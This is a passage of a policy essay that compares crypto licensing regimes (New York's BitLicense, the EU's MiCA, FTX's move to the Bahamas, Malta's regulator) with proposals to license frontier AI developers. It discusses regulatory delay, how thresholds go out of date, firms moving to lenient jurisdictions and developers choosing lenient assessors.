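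Five months later Facebook announced Libra, a planned stablecoin. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of something else, usually a national currency. Libra was to be tied to a basket of currencies, half of it dollars and 18 per cent euros. *Libra Project*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, cites European Central Bank staff who thought that Libra's reserve could become one of Europe's largest money market funds. In September 2020 the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands called for strict rules on such coins. The Commission promised that its coming proposal would deal with the matter, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission gives assurance that its legislative proposal will address concerns*. It published the proposal on 24 September. In the memorandum, the Commission described the crypto market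 as too small to threaten financial stability, but warned that "global stablecoins" might change that.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 24 November 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital finance* (2022), talks with the European Parliament began on 31 March 2022 and produced a political agreement on 30 June. MiCA entered into force on 29 June 2023. Its rules for stablecoin issuers applied from 30 June 2024 and its rules for exchanges and other service providers from 30 December 2024. The longest national transition periods ended on 1 July 2026.

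The service-provider rules began to apply 51 months after the formal proposal. The Council and Parliament spent only three of those months negotiating. Another 30 months followed the political agreement. Legal checks, translation and formal adoption took a year, and regulators and firms then had 18 months to write technical standards and prepare. Faster political negotiations could not have shortened those 30 months, but a shorter preparation period could have. New York, by comparison, allowed three weeks between its final rule and the day it took effect.

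The usual figures for New York and the EU measure different things, so they don't show that New York was simply twice as fast. The BitLicense took about 22 months from the first inquiry to the final rule, but only 11 from the first proposal. Counted from the March 2018 study, MiCA's service-provider rules took nearly seven years.

### What changed during the drafting

Libra, the project that had alarmed ministers, ended before MiCA was adopted. Its backers renamed it Diem, concluded from talks with US regulators that they could not launch it, and sold its technology in January 2022, two months before the final EU negotiations began. Regulators had stopped it without a new law. MiCA's strict rules for large stablecoins were still useful, because other companies' dollar stablecoins had grown enormously in the meantime.

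TerraUSD, a different sort of stablecoin, failed in May 2022. It was meant to stay at one dollar mainly because traders could exchange it for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna. When traders lost confidence, both coins collapsed and holders lost some $40 billion in market value. The Council and Parliament were negotiating the law at the time, and the Council referred to "recent events" when it announced the agreement. The preamble to the 2020 proposal had placed some coins of this type, known as algorithmic stablecoins, outside the stablecoin rules. The final preamble applies the rules regardless of how the issuer tries to keep the value stable. Slow drafting improved the law here, since a version adopted in 2021 would probably have kept the weaker wording.

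Delay does not easily explain why MiCA leaves crypto lending and borrowing to national law. Crypto lenders took customers' coins, paid interest on them and lent them out. On 12 June 2022 Celsius, one of the largest, stopped customers from withdrawing their coins, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. The negotiators reached their agreement on MiCA 18 days after the freeze, and formal adoption was still almost a year away, so legislators had time to see the problem and address it. They probably left lending out because reopening the list of regulated services would have put the whole compromise at risk.

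Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) are unique digital tokens that usually represent a picture or other collectible. A mass market for them emerged in 2021, after the Commission had published its proposal. The Council and Parliament excluded NFTs from the regulation unless they fell under one of the existing categories of crypto-asset, and told the Commission to assess within 18 months whether NFTs needed separate rules. Trading in NFTs fell steeply in 2022. The EU lost little by waiting, because a special NFT regime would have arrived after most of the market had disappeared.

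Decentralised finance, or DeFi, created a more lasting gap. In DeFi, programs on a blockchain let people trade or lend tokens without handing them to a company. It grew rapidly from the summer of 2020, just as the Commission was finishing its proposal. MiCA covers services that are only partly decentralised, but its preamble excludes those that run without any intermediary. This exclusion may have been unavoidable, because a licensing law needs a firm to license, and no firm runs some DeFi programs.

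New York's exemption for software, in NYDFS's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, leaves a similar gap for a different reason. Lawsky's example was a developer who provides wallet software for customers' personal use. Five years later, people who had published a lending program but did not control it could argue that the exemption covered them too, even though their users could lose everything if the program had a flaw.

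The rest of New York's scope kept up with new products. Lawsky's speech was mostly about payments, but the rule defines virtual currency as almost any digital unit that people use as a medium of exchange or a store of value, whether or not anyone administers it. Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, launched five weeks after the rule took effect, and thousands of new tokens followed. The department did not have to amend the definition to require a licence from firms that held these tokens for New Yorkers. It had trouble with approvals, because licensees needed permission for each new coin they offered. In June 2020 the department published a list of coins that every licensee could use and let licensees certify others themselves, according to Katten's *Potential Easing of Restrictions for New York Virtual Currency Business Licenses*. Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed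 Changes to BitLicense* (2020) described that month's package as the most significant change to the regime since 2015.

### The same delays applied to AI

Crypto had no single measure of how much its products changed while governments drafted rules, but AI has a rough one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Its "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Recent growth is faster. "When AI builds itself" (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate.

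Growth during a delay is two raised to the number of doublings, which is the delay divided by the doubling time. At four months per doubling, a 22-month delay contains five and a half doublings, so growth is about 45-fold (2^5.5).

| Length of the delay | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months (BitLicense, inquiry to final rule) | about 45-fold | about 11-fold |
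| 51 months (MiCA, proposal to service-provider rules) | about 6,900-fold | about 240-fold |

Suppose the drafters start work when the best model can do a task that takes a person one hour. At the faster rate, the best model available after 22 months could do a 45-hour task, slightly more than a working week. After 51 months, the best model could do a task that takes a person more than three years. At the slower rate, the figures are 11 hours after 22 months and six working weeks after 51.

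This arithmetic illustrates the effect of delay and is not a forecast. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR (May 2026) calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and three of the four results in the example are above that limit. Long delays also magnify small differences in the rate. Using the institute's 4.2 months instead of four lowers the figure of 6,900 to about 4,500.

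Some parts of a law remain useful even after a 45-fold increase in task length. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft, for example, makes as much sense for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for an hour. The provisions at risk of becoming outdated are those that depend on a particular level of technology, such as a list of required tests, a size above which a model needs a licence, or a security standard based on what hackers could do when it was written.

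### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's general law on AI in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. A system for screening job applicants would be high-risk and have to meet detailed requirements, while a spam filter would have almost none. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. The model behind it could screen job applicants, write software or draft a poem, so it had no obvious category under the proposed law.

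The Council and Parliament added general-purpose models to the AI Act during the negotiations and reached agreement in December 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the act's duties for developers of the riskiest models, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal, coincidentally the same interval as for MiCA.

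As with Terra, the delay helped. If the EU had finished the act in 18 months, it would have adopted it without rules for general-purpose models, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. But this was luck. A slow legislature can't count on the important event happening before the final vote, and New York completed its rule just before Ethereum launched.

The older part of the act has had more trouble. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus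 on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Unless the EU moves the date again, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act.

### How thresholds go out of date

Compute thresholds are popular because a developer can calculate its training compute in advance. Under the EU act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the main US proposals use 10²⁶. But better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, then in four years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 6 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but chips also become cheaper, so a lower one might cover hundreds of companies whose models are far from the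 frontier.

Revenue thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they take effect too late. A company earns money from a model after training it, and sometimes long after. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, raised a billion dollars in 2024 before it had a product. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes an early draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act that would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. By July the sponsors had dropped that condition for the lowest tier. Fixed revenue thresholds also become stricter without any decision by lawmakers, as inflation and market growth lift ordinary companies over them.

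A capability threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, tracks the danger most closely, but it is hard to measure. A test that separates models well one year may be too easy the next, as has happened to METR's tasks, and then it can no longer show which models are above the threshold. The threshold can also become outdated. Once every cheap model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders have used the same models to repair their software, requiring a licence for that capability burdens many people while protecting few. A capability threshold also can't be used for a development licence, which is required before there is a model to test.

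Of the three, compute is probably still the best first filter, because it is the only one a developer and an authority can both check before training starts. It needs a way to handle exceptions. Under the EU act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous.

### Ways to keep a law up to date

Legislators have several ways to avoid writing a new law each time the technology changes. One is to legislate in principles. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for developers, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date sooner than principles. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third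 parties watch closely how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

They acknowledge that this depends on their assumptions, two of which are in some tension. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but also that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, just as a patient may recognise good treatment without being able to prescribe it, but it is least plausible where the company knows far more than the regulator. They therefore also want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently.

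Principles also cause a particular problem in a licensing regime, because a company cannot act on its own reading of a vague rule and defend it later. If the only criterion is that the model be "safe", a refused applicant may not know what to change, and a court will struggle to find the refusal wrong. A licensing law should therefore make its entry conditions more specific than its continuing duties, even though specific conditions go out of date.

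A second approach is to let an agency write the details. MiCA lets the Commission adjust its definitions as markets and technology change, and New York's list of approved coins needed no vote in the state legislature. The New York department also issued guidance on the reserves behind dollar stablecoins in June 2022, a month after TerraUSD collapsed and two years before the EU's binding stablecoin rules took effect. But the body given the work may also be late, as with the missing standards under the EU AI Act. In the United States, an agency also needs a clear grant of power, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024).

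Legislators can also give an agency power to change the threshold itself. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as training methods and hardware improve. This remedy is quick and narrow, and probably the most useful one for AI. However, developers who plan a training run a year or more ahead may find that they need a licence they did not need when they ordered the chips. Applying each change only to training runs that begin some months later would solve most of this problem. Developers would still have an incentive to lobby the agency for a threshold just above their own next model.

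The weakest remedy is the review clause, which requires someone to reexamine the law later. MiCA's final text required the Commission to report on DeFi, lending and NFTs by the end of 2024. Such a report can recommend a new law, but that law would then need its own proposal, negotiations and preparation period. The early US draft would have required the director of a federal AI centre to recommend each year, from 2028, whether to update key definitions. Annual recommendations take little effort and draw regular attention to outdated definitions, but changing the definitions would still take a separate step.

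The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, favours starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A duty to publish safety practices stays current because developers have to update what they publish. It works well when the problem is ignorance about what companies do, but it is a poor substitute for a licence if the worry is that a company will disclose a dangerous practice and continue it.

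### The cost of discretion

Except for transparency, the remedies that act quickly give officials more discretion. That is the main drawback of a law that can keep up with new products, and the drafters of crypto rules met it repeatedly. MiCA's draft let national regulators reject certain stablecoins that posed a "serious threat" to financial stability, monetary policy or monetary sovereignty. cep's *Regulating Crypto Assets*, a brief from a German think tank, objected that this gave regulators too much leeway to block projects they disliked. New York answered start-ups' complaints with a conditional licence, and Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Virtual Currency Regulation* (2015) noted the "broad power" it gave the superintendent. This discretion helped small firms, but it also made their position depend on one official's opinion of them.

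The danger is greater in AI because a regulator that can move a threshold or reinterpret a principle may be deciding whether a particular company can sell its main product. This leaves the same room for political favouritism that the Center for American Progress saw in the events of June 2026. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal reduce this risk but also slow the regulator down. Legislators who want speed without arbitrary decisions therefore have to choose which decisions should be made quickly. Adjusting a threshold within legal limits gives a regulator much less power than deciding case by case what counts as safe.

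### Fast orders and slow laws

Governments can issue executive orders faster than they can pass laws, but the record so far is not encouraging. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on very large training runs, with a threshold so high that, as Schuett and colleagues observe, it covered only systems more advanced than any in existence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. His administration's intervention over Anthropic's models in June 2026 was faster still, but it published no standard for other developers to follow. An order is quick because a president can issue it alone, but this also lets the next president cancel it. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on compliance may reasonably wait to see if the order survives.

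Orders issued quickly also miss the corrections that slow procedures produce. The New York department was writing rules under its existing powers, so in principle it could have moved quickly, but state law required it to publish the draft and take comments. If it had been able to impose its first draft in July 2014, firms would have had to collect information about strangers that they could not get, and software developers would have been unsure whether they were breaking the law. Lawsky admitted that regulators are usually "slow moving and plodding" and may approve a technology after it is out of date, but he also thought that some of the caution was good.

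The argument for speed is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. Customers of a failed exchange may get some money back years later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. In that situation, a short emergency order like the one in the FRONTIER Act would be defensible even if officials got some details wrong. Running a whole licensing regime this way is much harder to justify, because applicants would have to plan multi-year projects under rules that might change in a month.

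## Firms that move to lenient jurisdictions

An authority can license only the firms its law covers, so a firm that dislikes the conditions may try to avoid being covered. Crypto firms did this by dropping the customers whom the law protected, putting their headquarters in a more lenient country, or, within the EU, choosing which national authority would license them. Whether AI developers would do the same depends mostly on what they would lose by doing so.

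### When leaving pays

Imagine a firm that already does business in a place when the government there introduces a licence. The firm earns more by leaving if

C > L + M

C is the yearly cost of complying, including any profit lost to delays. L is the yearly profit, before compliance costs, that the firm would lose by leaving. M is the yearly cost of moving, which is the one-off cost spread over the years in which the firm expects to benefit.

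The table applies this to two imaginary firms. All the figures are invented.

| | Small exchange, licence in one state | Frontier developer, national licence |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost of compliance | $200,000 | $300 million |
| L, profit lost by leaving | $80,000 | $6 billion |
| M, cost of moving | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| L + M | $90,000 | $8 billion |
| Result | C is larger, so the firm leaves | C is smaller, so the firm stays |

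M is tiny because the exchange only has to close some accounts and block new ones. If it had ten times as many customers in the state, L would be about $800,000 and the exchange would stay, because lawyers, audits and written policies cost about the same however many customers a firm has.

For the developer, L depends on what the law covers. If it covers only training inside the country, the developer can train abroad and still sell at home, so L falls to zero. The developer would still stay, because C is $300 million and moving would cost $2 billion. But if waiting for permission delayed its releases and cost it another $2.5 billion a year, C would rise to $2.8 billion and the developer would leave. If the law covered everyone who sells models in the country, L would be $6 billion again, and the developer would stay despite the delays. A government worried about losing developers can therefore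 decide faster, or apply the law to sales, before it considers weakening the safety conditions.

### The exit from New York

Firms that already served New Yorkers had until 8 August 2015 to apply for a BitLicense. ShapeShift, which let people swap one digital currency for another without opening an account, cut off New York about a week after the final rule came out, according to the Fortune journalist Roberts (2015) in *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*. After the deadline, *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015) named ten more firms that had left and reported that 22 companies had applied. WAMC (2015), a public radio station in Albany, listed the same ten and ShapeShift, and the technology site SiliconANGLE (2015) added Bitcoinpaygate and Coinfloor, bringing the total to 13 named firms.

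Few of the 13 can be shown to have moved, although the press called this an exodus. Kraken was in San Francisco and Bitfinex in Hong Kong, as CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York* notes, and both simply stopped serving New Yorkers. Bitfinex gave its New York customers a week to withdraw their money, then converted any remaining coins to dollars. LocalBitcoins also blocked its New York users. Roberts writes that some companies headquartered in the state did move out, but he doesn't say which or how many.

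Kraken's chief executive, Jesse Powell, explained the decision in terms very close to the inequality, telling CoinDesk that the entire New York exchange market was not worth the cost of compliance and that growing competition in the US had played a part. The withdrawal affected "several thousand" clients. Coinsetter, a small exchange, told Roberts that it had spent nearly $50,000 on its application, and Bitstamp, a larger one, put its cost at about $100,000. If Kraken had faced Bitstamp's cost and had 5,000 clients in New York, it would have needed to earn $20 from each just to pay for applying.

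Kraken also complained that it would get little in return. The licence did not guarantee it a bank account or protect it from unlicensed competitors, and it would still have needed other permits to handle money. Coinsetter's chief executive, Jaron Lukasiewicz, disliked the rules too but applied, partly because he thought a licence might reassure customers and partly to avoid the legal risk of serving New Yorkers without one. Taking that risk was a third option for firms, since nobody yet knew how quickly the department would act against those that ignored the law.

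Most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase and Circle. The main exception was Bitfinex, which could presumably have afforded to apply, since SiliconANGLE put its share of bitcoin trading at almost 20 per cent. But the inequality depends on how much a firm earns in the place that requires the licence, and an exchange in Hong Kong could do very well without New York.

Three years later, ShapeShift's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" at a Manhattan conference where he and Powell explained why their companies had left (Wieczner 2018). He was not a neutral judge, and a licence is supposed to keep some firms out. New Yorkers may have been better off without some of the firms that left. Hackers stole nearly 120,000 bitcoins from Bitfinex in August 2016, a year after it announced its withdrawal. A better criticism is that the cost of applying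 sorted firms by how much they earned in New York, which has little to do with how safe they were. That cost would have driven away a careful start-up with 200 customers there but been worth paying for a careless exchange with 200,000.

### FTX in the Bahamas

In 2021, FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau, in the Bahamas, and kept its customers. The Bahamas had passed a law for crypto firms, the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, in 2020. FTX set up a local company in July 2021 and obtained approval under the act in September.

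Crypto executives later blamed the United States for this choice. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, argued that customers and trading went offshore because American regulators had failed to provide clear rules. In Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026), Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow there, argues instead that US securities law was clear enough, and that FTX avoided it because compliance would have forced it to give up a profitable business full of conflicts of interest. The Bahamas offered a single regulator, easy access to policymakers, low taxes and rules written for crypto.

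Both men had a stake in their version of events. Armstrong's company was fighting the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Reiners was arguing against a crypto bill that a Senate committee was about to consider. Reiners has the stronger case on one point, because clearer American rules would have attracted FTX only if they had let it keep operating as it did. But FTX moved from Hong Kong, so American law can at most explain why it did not choose the United States. Taxes, or Hong Kong's strict pandemic quarantine, may have mattered as much as any licensing rule.

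Moving to the Bahamas was cheap for FTX. An exchange needs offices, some programmers and rented servers, and FTX's customers could keep trading on the same website. The Bahamas had good reasons to welcome the company. Tourism and offshore finance made up about 70 per cent of the economy, Reiners reports, and a hurricane and the pandemic had shown the risk of depending on them.

Reiners says the Bahamian law prohibited or restricted much of what FTX went on to do, but the regulator lacked the resources to supervise a global company. It also did not supervise Alameda Research, the trading firm to which FTX transferred billions of dollars. The Bahamas replaced the law with a stricter one in 2024. A government that wants to know whether firms have somewhere lenient to go would therefore have to find out how many examiners regulators elsewhere have and whether they have ever refused an applicant,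 because comparing statutes would reveal little.

### Choosing an authority inside the EU

Passporting lets a crypto firm licensed in Malta serve the same customers as one licensed in France, so a firm loses no customers by choosing Malta. If the firm has no European office yet, it also has almost no moving costs, and even a small difference in cost or speed between two authorities can decide where it applies. *MICA CASP authorisations*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes each national authority as a gatekeeper for the single market.

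Malta became the test case for concerns about lenient crypto licensing in the EU. In April 2025, the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, decided to review how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one crypto firm, which ESMA did not name. CoinGeek, a crypto news site, cites a Reuters report from June 2025 in which an unnamed senior official asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly.

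ESMA's summary, published on 10 July, found that the MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for authorisation, according to BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business site. When the MFSA granted the licence, it had not yet settled material questions about the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and anti-money-laundering controls. The reviewers could not see why the MFSA had not used the application to make the firm fix these problems first, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. An authority has the most power over a firm just before it grants the licence, and the MFSA gave up that power by licensing the firm before these problems were fixed.

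MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall. Its head of supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that the authority would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September. He also pointed to Malta's pre-MiCA crypto regime, under which more than 180 companies registered at first but only 13 got a licence.

The review is good evidence that one authority licensed one firm too soon, but weak evidence of passport shopping, because it did not compare Malta with other countries or ask why the firm had applied there. Crypto firms might have chosen Malta simply because it had been dealing with the industry since 2018. But a regulator that approved firms quickly to attract them would probably produce similar records.

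The market authorities of three larger countries, Italy, France and Austria (Consob, AMF and FMA), objected publicly on 15 September 2025 in a press release, *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework* (2025). The paper behind it, *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, accepts that a platform may legitimately serve all of Europe from one member state, but warns that this encourages authorities to compete for firms. It asks the EU to put the largest crypto firms under ESMA's direct supervision, to prevent "opportunistic choices between jurisdictions". The three authorities had an interest in this, since they stood to lose firms to smaller countries, but they also had a real grievance. A French law of 2019 had let the AMF demand an independent audit of an applicant's cyber security. The European Commission took the view that authorities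 could not require such certification under MiCA, so a strict authority couldn't keep its own stricter test, even for firms willing to apply there.

The Commission went further than the three had asked. On 4 December 2025 it published the package of laws described in Mondaq's *The Market Integration Package*, which would have put all crypto service providers under ESMA's supervision. The member states' finance ministers agreed the main points of a negotiating position on 9 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE face un pas important în direcția consolidării Uniunii economiilor și investițiilor* reports that they dropped the Commission's blanket rule, so that only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA immediately. Talks with the European Parliament could begin only after Parliament had agreed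 its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*.

In a response published on 30 September, ESMA still asked for changes to MiCA that would prevent supervision from diverging between countries, according to Mondaq's *Response To The European Commission's Consultation On The Review Of MiCA*. The ministers' version would probably solve most of this problem, because the ten largest platforms handle about 90 per cent of crypto trading. Smaller firms could still choose which national authority supervises them, and a growing firm would have a reason to stay just below whatever size counts as significant.

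### Rules that follow the customer

Regulators usually respond to relocation by basing licence requirements on whom a firm serves rather than where it is located. A firm in Hong Kong needed a BitLicense to deal with New York residents, so Bitfinex had to give up its customers in New York. MiCA likewise requires a licence from anyone who provides crypto services in the EU. These rules raise L because a firm that moves away still needs the licence to keep its customers in the jurisdiction it left.

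MiCA lets a foreign firm serve a client in the EU without a licence if the client approached the firm on their own initiative, which is called reverse solicitation. Some exception makes sense, because otherwise a small exchange in Singapore might break European law whenever a German found its website and opened an account. Article 61 is meant to keep the exception narrow. If the firm advertises in the EU, or someone else does so on its behalf, the approach no longer counts as the client's own initiative, regardless of the contract's terms. The firm also can't use one such approach to market new kinds of crypto-assets or services to the client.

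It is hard to prove whether the firm or the customer made the first approach. The firm holds most of the records, and a customer who saw a paid recommendation in a video may not remember it or know that it was paid for. A regulator could try to show that a firm with 50,000 French customers must have advertised to them, but it would first need to know how many French customers the firm has. AMF, FMA and Consob call the practice "intrinsically problematic" and want the EU to limit it as far as possible.

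The three authorities also describe global companies that set up a small licensed broker in the EU whose only role is to pass orders to the company's main platform outside the Union. The customer deals with a licensed firm, but the trading takes place where MiCA's rules on market manipulation and conflicts of interest do not apply. The authorities want brokers to send orders only to platforms subject to MiCA or equivalent law.

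Rules based on the customer's location also depend on the firm knowing that location. ShapeShift did not ask its users to open accounts, so it probably had little besides their IP addresses to show where they were, and anyone can disguise an IP address with cheap software.

### What an AI developer could move

A frontier developer could move its legal seat, its staff, its model training, the servers that run its models for customers, or the model weights. Some of these would cost far more to move than others.

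Moving a company's legal seat is mostly paperwork, and it achieves little unless the company's operations move too. A company registered in Bermuda still does its work in California if its researchers and computers are there. Staff are harder to move because they need visas, homes and schools, and the most valuable could easily find another job in San Francisco.

Training is the hardest of the five to move. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that it needs huge, visible and expensive data centres and a steady supply of the newest chips, and that many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of 2024's leading chips, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Bahamas suited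 FTX, but it uses only a small fraction of five gigawatts and so could not host such a run.

The chips also give governments leverage over developers that they never had over exchanges. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Belfield suggests that governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if the companies accept oversight. Under a later international agreement, countries without a certified regulatory regime could not import the chips at all. This would address both lenient countries and the firms that might move there, but Belfield expects that such institutions could take years or decades to build.

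Still, a developer can rent a data centre abroad instead of building one, and its engineers can run the training from their home country. Several countries have the money and spare electricity to build large data centres. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a very large one in Abu Dhabi, which needed American approval for its chips. The American government can therefore do a lot to prevent training from moving to a place it distrusts, while a government that controls no part of the chip supply, such as Britain's, can do much less.

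All this depends on frontier training staying so large. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites.

Once a model is trained, it can reach customers almost anywhere. Most businesses use frontier models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Those servers can be in another country or spread over several. Providing a model this way is much like running a crypto exchange, since the provider needs only a website, a way to take payment and willing customers. Published weights move even more easily, and once people run the model on their own computers, there is no provider for an authority to license or block.

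### Licensing training or licensing sales

A government could therefore require a licence to train a model in its territory or to sell access to a model there, and the two requirements cover different cases.

| Case | Licence to train in the country | Licence to sell in the country |
|---|---|---|
| A home developer trains abroad and sells at home | Not covered | Covered |
| A foreign developer offers access over the internet | Not covered | Covered, though some users will evade a block |
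| A home developer trains a model only for its own use | Covered | Not covered |
| A thief could steal the weights during training | The authority can demand protection beforehand | The authority has no say until the developer applies to sell |
| A foreign developer publishes its weights | Not covered | Covered only if the law also binds those who host or use them |

Developers would find it harder to escape a licensing requirement by moving if it applied to sales. The EU AI Act already applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Businesses would mostly obey a ban on unlicensed models, because a bank or hospital that buys from a foreign developer leaves a record of contracts and payments. Such a law should not copy MiCA's exception for reverse solicitation, which lets foreign firms serve customers who approach them first, without some limit on the customer's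 size, because almost every company that buys access to a model could say it had approached the developer.

How well a licence requirement works depends on the size of the market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, observe that the UK lacks the EU's "market-shaping power". To use invented figures, a developer that earns $4 billion a year in the EU would accept a licence that costs it $100 million, but one that earns $60 million in a small country would leave, as Kraken left New York.

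Small countries could respond by recognising each other's licences, so that developers need to apply only once. That would lower the cost of getting licensed and make it worthwhile for developers to stay. It would also recreate the EU's passport system for crypto firms, in which a licence from one member state is valid in all of them, and developers would apply to whichever authority was quickest. Countries that share a licence would do well to agree first on who can review a lenient member's decisions, which the EU is still negotiating several years after it adopted MiCA, its crypto regulation.

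### Would developers leave?

Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst, argues in his essay *Offshore* (2023) that AI companies will behave like tax evaders. He imagines a company in Bermuda that licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, runs the model in a rented Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey. No single authority could see the whole arrangement. He also expects American states to compete for AI firms, as Delaware does for company registrations.

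Nussbaum's best example is shipping, which answers the objection that data centres are too big to hide. Cargo ships are enormous and easy to track, but their owners register many of them in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety and working conditions. Nussbaum argues that if owners can do this with a ship, they can certainly do it with software.

But a shipowner can change a ship's registration without moving the ship or losing customers, so L is zero and M is a fee. A developer that moved its training would have to find chips and power elsewhere. Governments have also partly solved the problem for shipping by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports and detaining the dangerous ones, whatever flag they fly. This in effect makes safety a condition of access to the market. Nussbaum's imaginary company generates political misinformation, for which a small or older model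 would be enough, and is not a frontier developer. He concedes that the most effective systems belong to large firms with much to lose, and bases his prediction on models becoming smaller and cheaper.

No country requires frontier developers to have a licence, so there is no direct test of whether licensing would drive them abroad. The nearest cases suggest that developers hold products back more readily than they move. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened, and restored it about a month later with changes. In 2024 Meta said that it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Neither company relocated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also still headquartered in California despite its frontier safety law, though that law is far less burdensome than a licence that could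 delay a release.

A strict licence would give developers more reason to move. If an authority took six months to review each model while competitors abroad released theirs, the cost C could run into billions of dollars, and a developer might well start looking at data centres in other countries. It would probably build its next cluster abroad and leave its existing ones where they are, so the government might not notice the move for several years.

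### Choosing an assessor

If governments license private assessors, developers can look for a lenient assessor without moving to another jurisdiction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose their own assessor, and every assessor's report would satisfy the same legal duty, just as every MiCA licence gives access to the same market. Switching assessors requires little more than briefing a new team.

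Assessors would be more tempted to be lenient than Malta's authority was. A national authority is a public body with other firms to supervise, while an assessor depends on fees from its clients. Very few companies would be large enough to need an assessor, so losing a single client could cost it a large part of its income. Suppose a strict assessor would recommend a repair that costs the developer $50 million and a lenient one would not. The developer would save money by hiring the lenient one even if it charged $20 million more.

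The bill would limit what a developer gains by choosing a lenient assessor. Assessors could not block a release, so a lenient report would give the developer a clean record but no additional permission. The government would also see every report and could notice if one assessor never found anything wrong, but it would need enough expertise to tell whether that assessor was lenient or its clients were careful.

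ESMA's review of Malta suggests a manageable way to check assessors' work. Each year, the government could have outside experts go through the files of a few finished assessments, looking for problems that the assessor noticed but left open. It could also assign assessors to developers, which would end shopping for lenient assessors, although a developer might then get a team that does not know its systems. A milder rule would let developers choose their first assessor but require them to keep it for several years and to publish their reasons if they leave early.

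## What a licence says about a weak firm

Malta's authority licensed a crypto firm before settling material questions about its business, and customers elsewhere in the EU had no way of knowing, because a licence doesn't show how carefully the regulator examined the firm. People who trust the licence may give money to a firm they would otherwise have avoided, so a law meant to protect them can leave them worse off.

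### How much a licence tells customers

Economists treat a licence as a signal, an observable fact from which people infer something they cannot see. Customers can't inspect an exchange's books, but they can find out whether an authority has licensed it. What they should infer from a licence depends on how well the authority tells sound firms from weak ones.

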